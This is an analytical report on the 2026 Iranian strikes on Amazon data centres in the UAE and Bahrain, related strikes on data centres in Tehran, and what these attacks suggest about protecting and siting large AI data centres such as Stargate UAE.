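The Amazon Web Services region in the United Arab Emirates has three zones. In its incident log, Amazon Web Services (2026) reported that objects had struck a data centre in one of them on Sunday 1 March and started a fire. Firefighters then cut off the power, including the generators. The log gives the time as 4.30 am Pacific time, which is 4.30 pm in the UAE. Some accounts, including *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defence institute, say the attack came before sunrise, but they have probably mixed up the time zones.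 A second UAE zone lost power the next morning, and so did one in Bahrain.

Amazon at first blamed "a localized power issue". Late on 2 March it confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE sites directly and that another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, it is unclear whether that drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else.

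Iran put these buildings out of action with Shahed 136 drones, which carry far less explosive than the bombs Israel dropped on Osirak. On satellite images with three-metre resolution, the analysis firm SynMax could see little more than a change to the roof of one Amazon site in the UAE. But the drones had also cut the power supply, and water used to fight the fire caused further damage.

The loss of the second UAE zone mattered much more than the loss of the first. Amazon's main storage service can survive the failure of one zone, and it worked normally until the second went down. After that, people in the UAE could not use many banking and food-delivery apps.

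This kind of redundancy works best when failures are independent. If each of three zones had an independent 1% chance of failing in any given month, at least two would fail in the same month only about once in 280 years. Deliberate attacks aren't independent, because an enemy targeting the company can hit two zones in a day.

No public account mentions a death or injury at an Amazon site. Iranian attacks of all kinds had killed 13 people in the UAE by 9 April and three in Bahrain by 11 June, so the March strikes on data centres must have killed very few people, if any.

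### The later strikes in Bahrain

On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, named 18 large American companies as military targets, accusing them of helping to kill Iranian officials. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center* reports that the IRGC set a deadline of 8 pm on 1 April and told employees and nearby residents to leave.

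That day Iranian missiles hit the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, at Hamala, where Amazon keeps some of its equipment. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises and blamed "Iranian aggression", according to LatestLY. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike. Amazon later disclosed that it had lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which took the whole region offline. The Hamala strike is the most likely cause of that loss.

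The IRGC also said on 2 April that it had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's government called this false, according to China Daily (2026), and no evidence of damage has emerged.

Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again in July, after the fighting resumed. On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed the company's central data infrastructure there with several cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran called the attack retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction in south-western Iran. The IRGC gave a different reason on Telegram, saying that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence.

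At first, neither Amazon nor the American and Bahraini governments confirmed the attack. European satellite images later showed damage to two data centres, in the towns of Askar and Zallaq, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The conflict monitor ACLED, cited by ICTbusiness, dates the hits on Askar to 18 and 21 July and the hit on Zallaq to 24 July. The images support Iran's claim that missiles hit the buildings, but not its claim that the attack destroyed Amazon's operations in Bahrain, which had been offline since April.

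Since the region was already offline, the July strikes could do little immediate harm to Amazon's customers. The strikes may have destroyed equipment that Amazon still hoped to recover. But Iran's main aim was probably to be seen retaliating, and hitting a damaged data centre would serve that purpose almost as well as hitting a working one.

### Data centres in Tehran

Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* says that the United States and Israel bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March in response to Iran's attacks on Amazon. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) also says that the United States hit an Iranian data centre in response. Neither gives evidence of the motive. American and Israeli aircraft had already been bombing Tehran for days, and the anonymous website Iran Prism's *Iran Today* says that two data centres hit around that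 time were linked to the IRGC. If so, the attackers might have chosen them even if Iran had not attacked Amazon.

On 11 March a missile destroyed a building in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays the salaries of much of Iran's military. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) calls the building a digital security centre, The Jerusalem Post calls it the bank's data centre, and an Iranian news agency described it only as an administrative building. The Jerusalem Post expected the attack to delay salaries. Iran Prism reports that several night-shift employees died, but no other source has confirmed this.

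Iran responded by threatening to attack banks and other economic targets linked to the United States and Israel, according to Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026). A spokesman for Iran's military command said the enemy had left Iran no choice.

A strike on 6 April damaged a data centre, laboratories and the mosque at Sharif University of Technology, also in Tehran. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that the data centre supported Iran's national AI platform, which makes it the closest of these targets to an AI project. Israel said its attacks on universities targeted military infrastructure, and did not present this one as an attempt to slow Iranian AI.

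| Attack in 2026 | Surroundings | Deaths at the site | Effect on services | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March, two Amazon sites in the UAE | Exact locations not public | None reported | Two of three zones lost | Amazon confirmed direct hits |
| 2 March, Amazon site in Bahrain | Exact location not public | None reported | One zone lost | Amazon confirmed a drone landed nearby |
| 5 March, at least two data centres in Tehran | Capital city | Unknown | Unknown | Few details published |
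| 11 March, Bank Sepah in Tehran | City street | Several, by one unconfirmed account | Military salaries disrupted | Iranian media confirmed an attack |
| 1 April, Batelco headquarters in Bahrain | Hamala | None reported | Probably took the region offline | Bahrain confirmed a fire |
| 2 April, Oracle site in Dubai | City | None reported | None known | Iran claimed a hit, Dubai denied it |
| 6 April, Sharif University in Tehran | University campus | Unknown | Data centre for AI platform damaged | Iranian state media reported it |
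| 18–24 July, Askar and Zallaq in Bahrain | Two towns | None reported | Region already offline | Satellite images show damage |

The Gulf states that Iran attacked condemned the strikes as violations of their sovereignty and said they had a right to defend themselves. But Iran was also hitting their airports, hotels and energy plants, so their reaction does not show how much the data centres mattered to them.

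### Why Iran chose Amazon

RUSI thinks Iran very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose, because its drones were accurate enough and it soon published a list of American technology companies as targets. RUSI suggests Iran wanted to scare off investors, disrupt any military work the data centres might be doing, and make the war felt in daily life. It doubts that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using these particular buildings.

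Amazon shares a US military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three other companies. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made the data centres targets by tying Gulf AI deals to its own strategy and using commercial cloud systems in the war. It cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran.

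This does not show that anyone ran military software in the damaged buildings. Just Security notes that the Pentagon normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on American bases. Lawyers disagree about whether data centres like these are lawful targets. Moffet and Travers think Iran's March attacks were probably war crimes, while Just Security would consider a data centre a lawful target if enemy forces were using it.

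Iran's stated reason for the March attacks also suggests that it was unsure what the data centres did. State television said the IRGC wanted to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. If Iran was willing to attack without knowing what the machines did, a rival might also attack an AI data centre on a guess.

### Repairs and lost data

Amazon repeatedly underestimated how long repairs would take. On 1 March it expected to restore the first UAE zone within hours, and on 2 March it expected recovery to take at least a day. By the end of April it was telling customers in both countries that the work would take several months.

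Damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline in mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Amazon's dashboard still listed both regions as disrupted in mid-November. The company has promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least ten months.

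On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover any data its customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to be hit (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and was worse than Amazon had designed its services to withstand. Amazon's notice, which Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces, mentions the losses of March and April but not the July attacks.

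After the first attacks, Amazon urged its customers to move to other regions, and it says that most did so using backups or data they could still reach. Their services could restart abroad long before anyone repaired the original machines. An AI developer with a copy of its model abroad could do the same, although moving a large training run is harder than moving a banking app because few places have enough free chips.

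### Mountains, air defences and an unsigned lease

The attacks have also affected plans for much larger AI data centres. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a complex in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, and the first phase, Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion and draw 1 gigawatt.

In April 2026 Iran released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two sources confirming that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had attacked it during the war. The site's location had not been public, but keeping it secret gave the project little protection.

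The UAE originally planned a single campus of about 26 square kilometres. According to four people familiar with the plans, it will now probably spread the later phases across the country. Officials are considering building some data centres underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. They also plan to add air defences, and may use blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

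The Emirati plan is much closer to Iran's choice at Fordow and the advice of Burdette and Demelash than to MAIM's remote, exposed data centres. After missiles hit its data centres, the Emirati government seems to care more about keeping them running than about making a future attack less deadly.

The plans are not final. G42 says the work is going ahead as planned, and Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the project's cost or schedule. Builders are continuing with the first phase, whose first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026.

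OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant and eventually take 20% of the complex, but by mid-September it had not signed a lease, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may have made OpenAI more cautious, but it cannot explain the whole delay, because the first attack came nine months after the announcement. OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress in the UAE.

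CNN also reports that insurance for data centres is getting much more expensive, that some insurers are refusing to cover certain risks, and that some companies are reconsidering their projects. This supports the suspicion that private investors would not replace bombed data centres on the original schedule. But the Gulf states have plenty of money and still want to build, so the attacks have made expansion more expensive without stopping it.

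### What the attacks reveal about siting

Being near people did not protect these data centres. American and Israeli forces hit several in Tehran, a city of millions. Iran hit two in towns in Bahrain, whose main island is only about 50 km long. No public account gives the distance from the damaged UAE sites to the nearest homes. Moffet and Travers note that most data centres are in industrial areas with few residents, so Amazon's may have been further from housing than other buildings in the same city.

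An attacker may expect few deaths from hitting a data centre even in a town, because a small drone can wreck its power supply without harming anyone next door. Moving the data centre to the desert would hardly reduce the expected deaths from a drone attack, though it would reduce them more if the attacker used large bombs. The more widespread harm from the 2026 attacks came from the loss of banking and other services, which a remote location would not have prevented.

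Iran was already at war and firing at airports and hotels in the same countries, so it might well have attacked data centres even if it had expected some civilian deaths. Its warning to employees and neighbours before the April strikes suggests that it wanted to avoid some deaths, or at least to be seen trying. A government at peace might give civilian deaths much more weight when deciding whether to attack.

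The planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the site of Stargate UAE, is the closest example in this war of the remote facility that supporters of MAIM envisage. Iran threatened it but is not known to have hit it, while the Amazon sites were attacked repeatedly. This does not show that remote sites are safer, because Stargate UAE was unfinished and near a defended air base, and Iran could disrupt more services by hitting data centres that were already running. The air base also shows a possible drawback of building on empty land outside a city. Armed forces want such land too, so a data centre built far from civilians may be beside a base that is among an enemy's first targets.

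Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so these attacks are little evidence of whether a nuclear power would respond mildly to losing a remote data centre. They do give a reason to doubt that a response will be mild just because few people died. Moffet and Travers believe the strikes on Tehran's data centres were retaliation. If they are right, attacks that are not known to have killed anyone led to retaliation within four days.
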